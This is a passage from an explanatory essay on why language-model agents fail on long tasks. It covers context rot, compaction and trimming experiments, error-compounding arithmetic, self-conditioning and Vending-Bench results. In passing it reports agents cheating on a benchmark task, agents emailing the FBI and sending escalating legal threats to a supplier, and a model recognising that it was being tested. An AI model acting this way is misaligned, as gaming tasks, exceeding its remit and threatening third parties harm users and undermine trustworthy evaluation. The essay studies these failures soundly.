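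A retrieval test specifies what to look for, but an agent has to notice for itself that something it read 200 steps ago matters now. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested this on live websites. They split tasks in two so that the second half made sense only to an agent that remembered the first. For example, after finding hotels near an airport, the agent might have to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated browsing between the halves until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

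Without the insertions, the models completed 40% to 50% of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate had fallen from 44.4% to 2.7%, and that of the reasoning model o4-mini from 46.2% to 21.2%. In many runs, the agent repeated a useless action until it ran out of steps, although its prompt included advice on how to break out of loops. Programming agents behave similarly in long conversations. Albayaydh and colleagues describe agents that reread files, repeated failed tool calls, and wrote redundant summaries that used up more of the context window.

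In the web experiment, the inserted record both lengthened the history and left the agent on the last unrelated website, so the agent first had to work out that it was on the wrong site. In 40% to 72% of runs, depending on the model, it never returned to the right one, and it usually continued the latest inserted task instead. For example, an agent that should have been looking for a map of a Six Flags park in Mexico might keep searching for restaurants on Yelp. A much shorter history with the same misleading ending might have caused some of these failures. The models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

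### False beliefs in a game of Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a much longer task, in which an independent developer's agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro to finish Pokémon Blue twice. The second run took 406.5 hours, about half as long as the first. The model could read over a million tokens, but once the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal and gives no counts.

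The scaffold replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the accumulated summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations.

This arrangement preserved mistakes as well as facts. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea. Gemini confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Google calls it "context poisoning" when misinformation has entered many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. Undoing it could take a very long time, presumably because a model that corrects one copy still reads the others at the next step. The second instance of Gemini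 didn't reliably help, and its advice caused some fixations.

For the second run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. Several details it had confused with other versions of the game no longer caused errors, though the instruction may also have kept the agent from using helpful knowledge.

Later models have needed less help. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, one of the remakes, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Gemini's scaffold had supplied text from the game's memory, an automatic map of every tile it had explored, and two specially prompted copies of Gemini for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. This fits the training explanation, under which later models should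 depend less on their scaffolds. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe how the scaffold stored the game's history, so it is unclear how much of that history Fable 5 had to handle at once.

### Giving up with room to spare

The web and Pokémon agents often kept going without making progress. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found the opposite problem in agents that answer difficult questions by searching. They tested four open-weight models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5) with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. They used three benchmarks, of which BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch search the open web and BrowseComp-Plus searches a fixed collection of documents. Each agent could take up to 100 turns.

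The researchers had another language model label each run by how it ended. An agent could answer confidently, answer while expressing doubt in its reasoning, give up, or run out of turns or context before answering. The labels matched those of human experts in 98.7% of 300 runs.

In one question, the agent had to name the 2005 governor of a state that has the lowest population density in its country, shares its state bird with another state, and has a border of over 800 kilometres with a neighbouring state. The agent assumed the country was the United States and chose Alaska. It noted that Alaska fits only the first clue and suggested that the question might contain mistakes, but still named Alaska's governor. The correct answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, the governor of an Indian state.

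| How runs ended on BrowseComp, % | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5.0 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 32.8 | 29.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| Uncertain but right | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Confident but wrong | 11.6 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 33.6 | 19.6 | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Gave up | 19.8 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| No answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No BrowseComp run ended because the agent ran out of room in its context window or out of turns. In 45% to 58% of runs, the agent gave up or gave a wrong answer that it doubted. These two endings became more common as the history grew, while confident mistakes tended to come early. Harder questions take longer, which would explain some of this pattern. But the same endings were common among the failures on questions that a model answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts, so in those cases the agent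 probably stopped too soon.

Xia and colleagues also had a model label each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning its attempts kept failing or it was making no progress. Runs with more struggling were generally more likely to end in one of these two ways than other runs of similar length, and longer runs were more likely to do so than shorter ones with a similar share of struggling. These are only correlations, but *The Cost of Failure* (2026) supports them with an experiment in the text game ALFWorld. Adding three neutral steps to an agent's history lowered its success by about 6 percentage points, while adding three failed steps lowered it by 8 to 9. Separating the effect of text length from that of the number of steps requires a different experiment.

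When an agent gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer, the researchers prompted it to keep searching, up to twice in a run. On BrowseComp, this barely reduced the share of runs that ended that way, from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. The new instruction did not remove any of the failed searches from the prompt.

### Three ways to shorten the record

Xia and colleagues next changed the record itself. They compared seven procedures, which fall into three groups:

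- **Compaction.** The model summarises the record at a set length, after a set number of turns or, in one version, when half of the last ten turns showed the agent struggling.
- **Trimming.** The scaffold deletes old tool results without summarising them. It may keep only the last result once the record reaches a set length, or always keep the latest three turns in full. One version also adds a summary when the remaining record gets too long.
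- **Isolation.** The main agent hands part of the task to a sub-agent with its own context, which returns only a summary of what it found. In the kitchen, a sub-agent might search ten drawers and report back "two knives in drawer 4".

The table shows the results of four of these procedures on BrowseComp.

| Procedure | Qwen3.5: correct, % | Tool calls | No answer, % | GLM-4.7: correct, % | Tool calls | No answer, % |
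|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 35.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Compaction at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 41.6 |
| Trimming to the last result | 44.6 | 40.8 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Trimming to three turns, with summaries | 48.2 | 46.8 | 17.6 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 12.8 |
| Isolation | 54.0 | 57.4 | 30.4 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 42.6 |

Isolation raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 19 points without any change to the model, as the interface explanation predicts, but it took more than two and a half times as many tool calls. With compaction, Qwen3.5 almost stopped giving up or submitting doubtful wrong answers, but 38% of its runs reached the limit before it answered. Xia and colleagues conclude that these procedures work by getting the agent to search longer. A shorter record contains fewer failed attempts, so the agent keeps trying, sometimes successfully.

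The best procedure depended on the model. Isolation was best for Qwen3.5 and, in a smaller comparison, for GLM-5.0, whose accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 44.6% to 60.0%. For GLM-4.7, isolation was among the worst procedures across the three benchmarks, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the model being a weaker agent. With isolation, the main agent must decide when to delegate and what to ask for, whereas compaction and trimming happen automatically. Xia and colleagues recommend trimming with summaries for weaker models, to balance accuracy and cost.

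That rule is based on three models, and GLM-4.7 was only slightly weaker than Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp when both used the full record. The difference may depend more on how well each model delegates than on its general ability. Builders would need to test the procedures on the model they plan to use.

An agent's expressed uncertainty can also help filter its answers. Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times on each BrowseComp question with the full record, and the most common answer was right 52.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.3% when they discarded runs that ended without an answer or with an uncertain one before choosing the most common answer.

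Developers can also train a separate model to manage the record. *AdaCoM*, the system in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), learned to keep a note just after the user's request, listing its requirements, the candidates already rejected and the searches that had failed. Nobody had specified what the note should contain. It addressed the tendency of Kimi, one of the models paired with AdaCoM, to repeat itself. Without AdaCoM, 42.6% of Kimi's tool-use steps on an average task were repetitive.

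Managing the record can matter for the newest models too, and it doesn't always cost more. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, compared two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the default scaffold, which cost $26,000, and 99.9% for $19,000 with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between calls and compacted long conversations. Since the second scaffold combined both features, the comparison doesn't show how much compaction contributed.

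Shortening a record can also hurt performance. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps. The model succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history, 76.8% with summaries, and 53.2% when the scaffold dropped the oldest text. The full prompts peaked at only about 12,500 tokens on average, far below the limit of any current model. A record this short probably contains few useless attempts and many details the agent still needs, such as names and identifiers.

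### What summaries leave out

The right moment for a summary is hard to choose. If the scaffold waits until the window is nearly full, the agent may work for many steps with outdated or mistaken text in its prompt. A fixed schedule can interrupt the agent halfway through a search. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled summary that erased four facts the agent had already verified, leaving it to guess. The model that writes the summary also has a soft limit on how much text it can handle well. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model given 96,000 tokens to compress can miss much of the history and produce short, inconsistent summaries.

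Software faults can have the same effect. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a computer terminal, describes a run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because two length settings didn't match. The fallback kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Anyone looking only at the number of turns could have mistaken this for a fault in the model.

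A model can lose facts without hallucinating replacements. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, then compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of the facts, Claude answered 8 correctly and said the other 12 were missing. But these were direct questions, which make a gap easy to notice. An agent that has lost an instruction may have no reason to suspect it ever existed.

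Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied that kind of loss in stronger models. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch, or train small language models. The researchers triggered compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the shortest setting, the GPT models compacted their records 15 to 28 times per run on average. Triggering compaction earlier made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 out of 1 on reproducing papers when the trigger was 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 when it was 160,000.

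Some of the lost information didn't show up in the scores. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules, stated once at the beginning: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one or wrap it. Although all the models had been asked to preserve constraints, the first summary left out about one of these rules on average, and the tenth about two. Later summaries couldn't restore a rule that an earlier one had dropped. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51.

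The missing rules don't explain why some agents began to cheat, because in these runs the cheating started before the first compaction. Losing instructions is still worrying in ordinary use. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real programming sessions in which users gave instructions as they went. The next summary lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can recover many other details from the files it has created. A user's request to leave something alone isn't in any of those files. A household robot with the same tendency might still put away the knives but lose the instruction not to open one of the cupboards.

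### What summaries add

Min and Chen found that summaries also introduce new claims. In 21 of the 29 widely used agent systems they examined, the instructions for writing summaries call for decisions or next steps, so the model has to interpret the task as well as record what happened. In summaries written for OpenClaw, one of these systems, 67.7% of the 2,600 to-do items had no source in the environment's output or the previous summary. This is an upper estimate, because the model that checked for sources tended to miss some.

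An item in the summary with no source in the history isn't necessarily wrong, because a plan for the next step often has none. But once the scaffold has replaced the history with the summary, the agent can't distinguish the plan from an established fact. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the friend the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

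In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in the summary. Successful agents presumably follow their summaries too, so this count alone doesn't prove that the summaries were at fault. Min and Chen therefore had a second model check each entry for a source and deleted those without one. Across two benchmarks and two agent models, this raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, even though some of the deleted entries must have been sensible plans.

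### Notes the agent can look up

An agent can avoid relying on a single summary if it keeps information in files. The simplest way is to save the complete history before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it. When Salle and colleagues tried this, it didn't beat ordinary summaries on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent still has to realise that its summary is missing something before it will look in the saved history.

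Newer models seem to get more out of their own notes. Anthropic gave two models files to write in while they played the card game Slay the Spire. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced an experimental option in Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next. It also lets the model search the earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from the notes. The announcement includes no measurement of how much this helps.

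A searchable history could also help agents correct false beliefs like the one behind Gemini's search for tea. A mistaken note can survive in a file just as it can in a summary, but the original observation is still there, so the agent can find the mistake if it checks.

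## Whether long tasks fail because of long context or accumulated mistakes

Long tasks are hard because the record grows and because the agent gets more chances to make a mistake. An agent that used its record perfectly could still fail because of its mistakes, and a larger context window or a better summary wouldn't prevent that. Its developer would have to make each step more reliable or teach the agent to notice and repair its mistakes.

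### The arithmetic of many steps

Let p be an agent's per-step reliability, the probability that it gets one step right, and let H be the task's horizon, the number of dependent steps it needs. The simplest model assumes that p never changes, that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, and that the agent never repairs anything. The agent then finishes the task only if it gets every step right, which happens with probability

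p × p × … × p = pᴴ

To find how long a task can be before success drops to some level s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance (s = 0.5) of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. Suppose the kitchen robot has to open, look through and close each of thirty drawers, which takes ninety steps. It gets through all of them without a mistake 40% of the time if it is 99% reliable at each step, and 91% of the time if it is 99.9% reliable.

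LeCun (2024) applied this arithmetic to tokens in the slides for a talk at Harvard. If e is the probability that any one token takes the model outside the set of correct answers, an n-token answer is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only about 1 in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making this argument in September 2025.

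Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. A 64-step horizon requires 98.9% reliability per step, and a 128-step horizon requires 99.5%. On a single-step test, that improvement would be only about half a percentage point, which someone might mistake for a sign that progress was running out.

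This disagreement is about how far the error rate can fall, which the formula doesn't determine. If Rabanser and colleagues are right that raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%, each round of similar effort lets an agent manage tasks about ten times longer.

### When a mistake isn't final

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether real systems meet its assumptions. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

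The assumption that mistakes are permanent is weaker still. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter points out that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong answer and later correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer then goes down as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula can allow for this only if the whole text, including the mistake and its correction, counts as one of the correct answers. But then e is the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects, which could be far lower than the rate of all its mistakes.

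A small change to the model shows how much repair matters. Suppose that at each step an agent on the right track leaves it with probability e, and an agent off the track gets back with probability r. Over a long task, departures and returns balance, so the probability x of being on track settles where x·e = (1 − x)·r, which gives

x = r / (r + e)

An agent that goes wrong once in a hundred steps, and has a one-in-five chance of recovering at each step while off track, is on track about 95% of the time, however long the task. If the chance of recovery, r, is zero, the long-run share of time on track, x, is also zero, as in LeCun's prediction. r depends partly on the environment, since a robot can reopen a drawer it closed too soon but can't repair a broken glass.

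Whether mistakes are independent matters because clustered mistakes ruin fewer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes about 69 mistakes in a hundred tasks of 69 steps each. Those mistakes ruin half of the tasks if they are scattered at random, but only about seven tasks if they come in bursts of ten.

### A task with nothing to plan

An agent may fail a long task because it planned badly, lacked knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the last kind of failure, so they supplied all the knowledge in the prompt and the plan turn by turn. The prompt contains a dictionary of a hundred common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

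Sinha and colleagues first had models answer without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. The models had almost no trouble over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping a running total.

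Accuracy also fell as a run went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake couldn't lower later scores merely by being carried forward.

To test whether context length or earlier mistakes caused the failures, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, stayed nearly perfect. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches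 a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

For the large models in this experiment, at least up to a hundred turns, performance fell mainly because of earlier mistakes, and context length had very little effect. This self-conditioning matters only in tasks where the agent could still recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely. If a single mistake ruins the task, the run has already failed before self-conditioning starts.

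Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that earlier turns may have influenced the models less, because the scaffold deleted the reasoning from those turns and the models didn't refer back to their old answers. Self-conditioning remained when the team prompted ordinary Gemma models to reason step by step. This seems to favour the first explanation, but the Gemma models also kept all their old reasoning in the record, so the comparison doesn't separate the two.

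Deleting older turns helped models that didn't reason. Asking models to recheck the full sum at every turn worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of room in the context window, while the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could do no more than six. With reasoning, the limits were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected mistake in about 10,000 steps. With reasoning, models write a lot of text before they answer and do better as a result, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every extra token brings a model closer to failure.

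To see whether self-conditioning also occurs in tasks more complex than adding numbers, the team read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of failures in the household game ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Typically the agent repeated an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of one. Reading annotated runs can't establish that the earlier mistake caused the later one. The experiment in *The Cost of Failure* suggests a smaller effect, since adding neutral steps to an ALFWorld history did most of the harm that adding failed steps did.

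### Three versions of the same history

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, set out to test steps against length directly, running nine models 10,664 times on four synthetic tasks. In three of them the agent receives a stream of operations. It has to keep several account balances, follow one variable through a series of assignments, or make ordered edits to a short string. Mittal presented up to 32 of these operations in three ways:

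- one operation per turn, with the full history;
- one operation per turn, with only recent history and a carried-over state;
- all the operations in a single message.

Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened history, and 33% with a single message. The single-message result is statistically indistinguishable from the full-history result. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives failure, not the length of the context, and warns builders that trimming the history is likely to backfire.

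The warning has some support, but the conclusion about length doesn't follow. The shortened history also lacked the agent's own earlier work, which Mittal describes as a scaffold, so the poor results may only mean that agents do worse without information they need. None of the three conditions isolates length, which would require adding irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps fixed. A history of 32 short operations is also unlikely to strain a model's use of its context. Sinha and colleagues come closer to a clean test, because they changed the errors in a history while keeping its length and number of turns the same.

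Trimming older turns helped in one study and hurt in the other. In the running-total task, the agent needs only its latest total, so trimming removes past mistakes without removing anything it needs. When an agent keeps several balances, trimming can remove ones it still needs. Similarly, in the compaction experiments, compaction helped in long web searches but hurt in tasks with many names and identifiers.

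Mittal's fourth task is closest to ordinary agent work. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and must inspect each one with a tool to learn which comes next. The table shows results for five of the models. A sixteen-hop chain is equivalent to two eight-hop chains in a row, so if reliability stayed constant, the success rate at sixteen hops would be the square of the rate at eight. The last column gives that prediction.

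| Success, % | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | 16 hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three strongest models did much worse at sixteen hops than the formula predicts. Mittal reports that the formula fits better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but on this task the better models' performance seems to drop sharply. The rates are all consistent with just 15 attempts per entry, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 87% to 13%.

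On the longer tasks, accuracy also fell within runs, from an average of 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first mistake tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. This failure to recover could be due to self-conditioning, or the scoring may simply count a step that correctly updates a wrong balance as another error. In 21% of runs, at least one of the agent's outputs couldn't be read as a valid action, and this became more common on longer tasks. A scaffold that returned a clear error message and let the agent try again might prevent some of these failures, which would fit the interface explanation.

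Mittal then uses a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 to project success on tasks of realistic length, getting 42% over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. But 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 0.02, and to the power of 100 it is practically zero. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but Mittal most likely calculated success separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. For example, two agents with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.23 also average 0.61, yet their mean success is 46% over eight steps and 18% over a hundred, almost all of it due to the better one. If so, the 24% averages some agents that would nearly always fail with a few that would often succeed, and a company choosing an agent couldn't use it to tell which kind it was getting.

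The study is also limited because it tests none of the leading models of 2026. Its models include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Mittal writes that collapse on a long enough task is a mathematical certainty because no model reached perfect reliability. That is true only if an agent can't recover from its mistakes, and recovery is one of the abilities most likely to have changed since those models came out.

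### The delivery that hadn't arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a long task made of easy steps, designed by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Each model gets a simulated vending machine and $500, and must pay a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds suppliers through web search, orders stock by email and sets prices, while a sub-agent fills the machine and collects the cash. Each call includes at most the last 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent can save notes in three kinds of database. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually uses around 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

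Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run finished with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

Failed runs often began with a small misreading of a supplier's email. On the morning of the expected delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, though they might not come until later that day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing to put in it. A person would have checked again that afternoon. In a run that lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily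 legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the same misreading came before about 1,300 messages in which the model described its tool calls in words instead of making them.

The formula pᴴ describes these runs poorly. Under the formula, any mistake makes the whole task fail. In these runs, the first mistake did almost no harm, but the agent's response to it ruined the business. An agent could get 99.9% of its ordinary steps right and still fail this way if it treated the first surprise as a catastrophe.

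Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead at message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. After more than 800 messages, it noticed that a delivery email, which had been in its inbox for some time, was dated later than its attempt to fill the machine. It worked out what had happened and started selling again.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents collapsed because their memory filled up. Across nine models, the average day on which a model stopped selling correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day on which its history reached the token limit. Sonnet's memory filled on day 51, but it kept selling until day 102, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped on day 25 and didn't fill its memory until day 111. The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini with limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse.

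This is good evidence that the context window filling up wasn't the main cause, particularly for the models that failed before theirs was full. It is weaker evidence that memory played no part. Once Sonnet's history was full, every new message pushed out an old one, so the agent could have lost something important at any point in the next 51 days. The comparison is also based on nine averages, each taken over runs that varied widely.

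### From staying coherent to making money

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. It adds suppliers who cheat, deliveries that come late or never, and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Missing deliveries, which caused many runs to fail in 2025, are now an ordinary event that every agent has to handle.

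In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017, beating the previous best of $5,478. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, quotes Andon Labs on long-term coherence: "The best models don't struggle with this anymore." The company attributed the record to skill at negotiating, setting prices and finding a network of good suppliers. It also called Opus 4.6 the first model it had seen use its memory intelligently, because the agent checked its notes to see which suppliers had been good. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every simulated day but never read any of them.

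Scores have risen since then. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* with its later results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Model | Money after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
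| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

GPT-6 Astra's average could hide an occasional collapse, but the leaderboard gives a margin of $1,074 for its score, which is too small for any of its five runs to have ended in bankruptcy. If one run had ended with nothing, the margin would be at least $3,900, even if it is a standard error, the interpretation that makes it smallest. In 2025, every model tested had runs that derailed. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, says a run takes about 2,000 turns, far more than the 16 hops at which Mittal's models failed. The improvement since 2025 fits the training explanation, although the scaffold may also have changed between the two versions.

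A lower score no longer means that an agent lost track of what it was doing. Opus 5.5 earned less money than the older Opus 5. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had both earned less than Opus 4.7, which surprised the team enough that they suspected a fault in the test. Petersson attributes the drop in Opus 4.8 to Anthropic's decision, described in the model's system card, to remove a part of training meant to develop business skills, but nobody has tested this by restoring that part.

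新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about how the simulation sets demand. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and was partly right, since the rules provide for both. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. An agent could make these bad business decisions while keeping perfect track of its stock. The best score is still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn from the machine.

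Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, including a café in Stockholm, where Petersson describes a mistake that no amount of memory would have prevented. When the team asked the agent, which ran on a GPT model, to justify the café's opening hours, it studied the sales records and answered that the hours were ideal because the café made no sales outside them. But the café had never been open at any other time. A late delivery eventually arrives and corrects an agent's false belief, whereas this agent would never find evidence against its belief in the café's records unless it tried different opening hours.

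## Whether an agent can learn which actions are possible and what they do

Agents in new environments often need to experiment, as the Stockholm café agent did, because nobody has told them which actions will work or what they do. If a kitchen's drawers open by voice command, a robot could learn this by being told, by being trained in similar kitchens, or by trying things until a drawer opens. The first systems relied on being told or trained.

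### Plans that no simulator could run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 break household chores into steps. Human judges considered about 78% of its plans correct, compared with 70% of plans written by people. But VirtualHome, a household simulator, could run only about 8% of GPT-3's plans. A plan might include a step that a person would understand but that matched no command in the simulator, or leave out an obvious step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

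Huang and colleagues left the model alone and translated its output. A second network converted each proposed step, and each action the simulator allowed, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a phrase. For a step with vector x, the scaffold chose the allowed action whose vector a had the highest cosine similarity to it:

C(x, a) = (x · a) / (|x| |a|)

This is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The scaffold then replaced the original step in the prompt with the chosen action, so the model wrote its next step from a prompt that contained the real command. With this method and a well-chosen example in the prompt, the share of plans that could run rose from 18% to 79% for Codex, then a code-writing model and not yet an agent. The share that judges considered correct fell from about 65% to 55%.

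That fall isn't surprising, because the nearest allowed action may not do what the step intended. In a kitchen without a dishwasher, "put the knives in the dishwasher" might become "put the knives in the cupboard", much as one of the models in *HEAL* turned on the shower when there was no washing machine. The translation also ignores the state of the room, so "open the drawer" counts as a valid command even if the drawer is locked.

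### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Google's SayCan takes the state of the room into account. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a robot 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". The language model estimates how likely each skill's description is as the next step of the instruction. A separate network estimates from the camera image whether the skill would succeed. Reinforcement learning had trained this network with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts is an estimate of the probability of success. For instruction i and state s, the robot picks the skill k with the highest product:

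score(k) = P(k | i) × P(success | k, s)

Suppose the owner asks the agent to put the knives in the dishwasher, but there is no dishwasher and one knife is on the counter. Three of the skills might score as follows, using made-up numbers.

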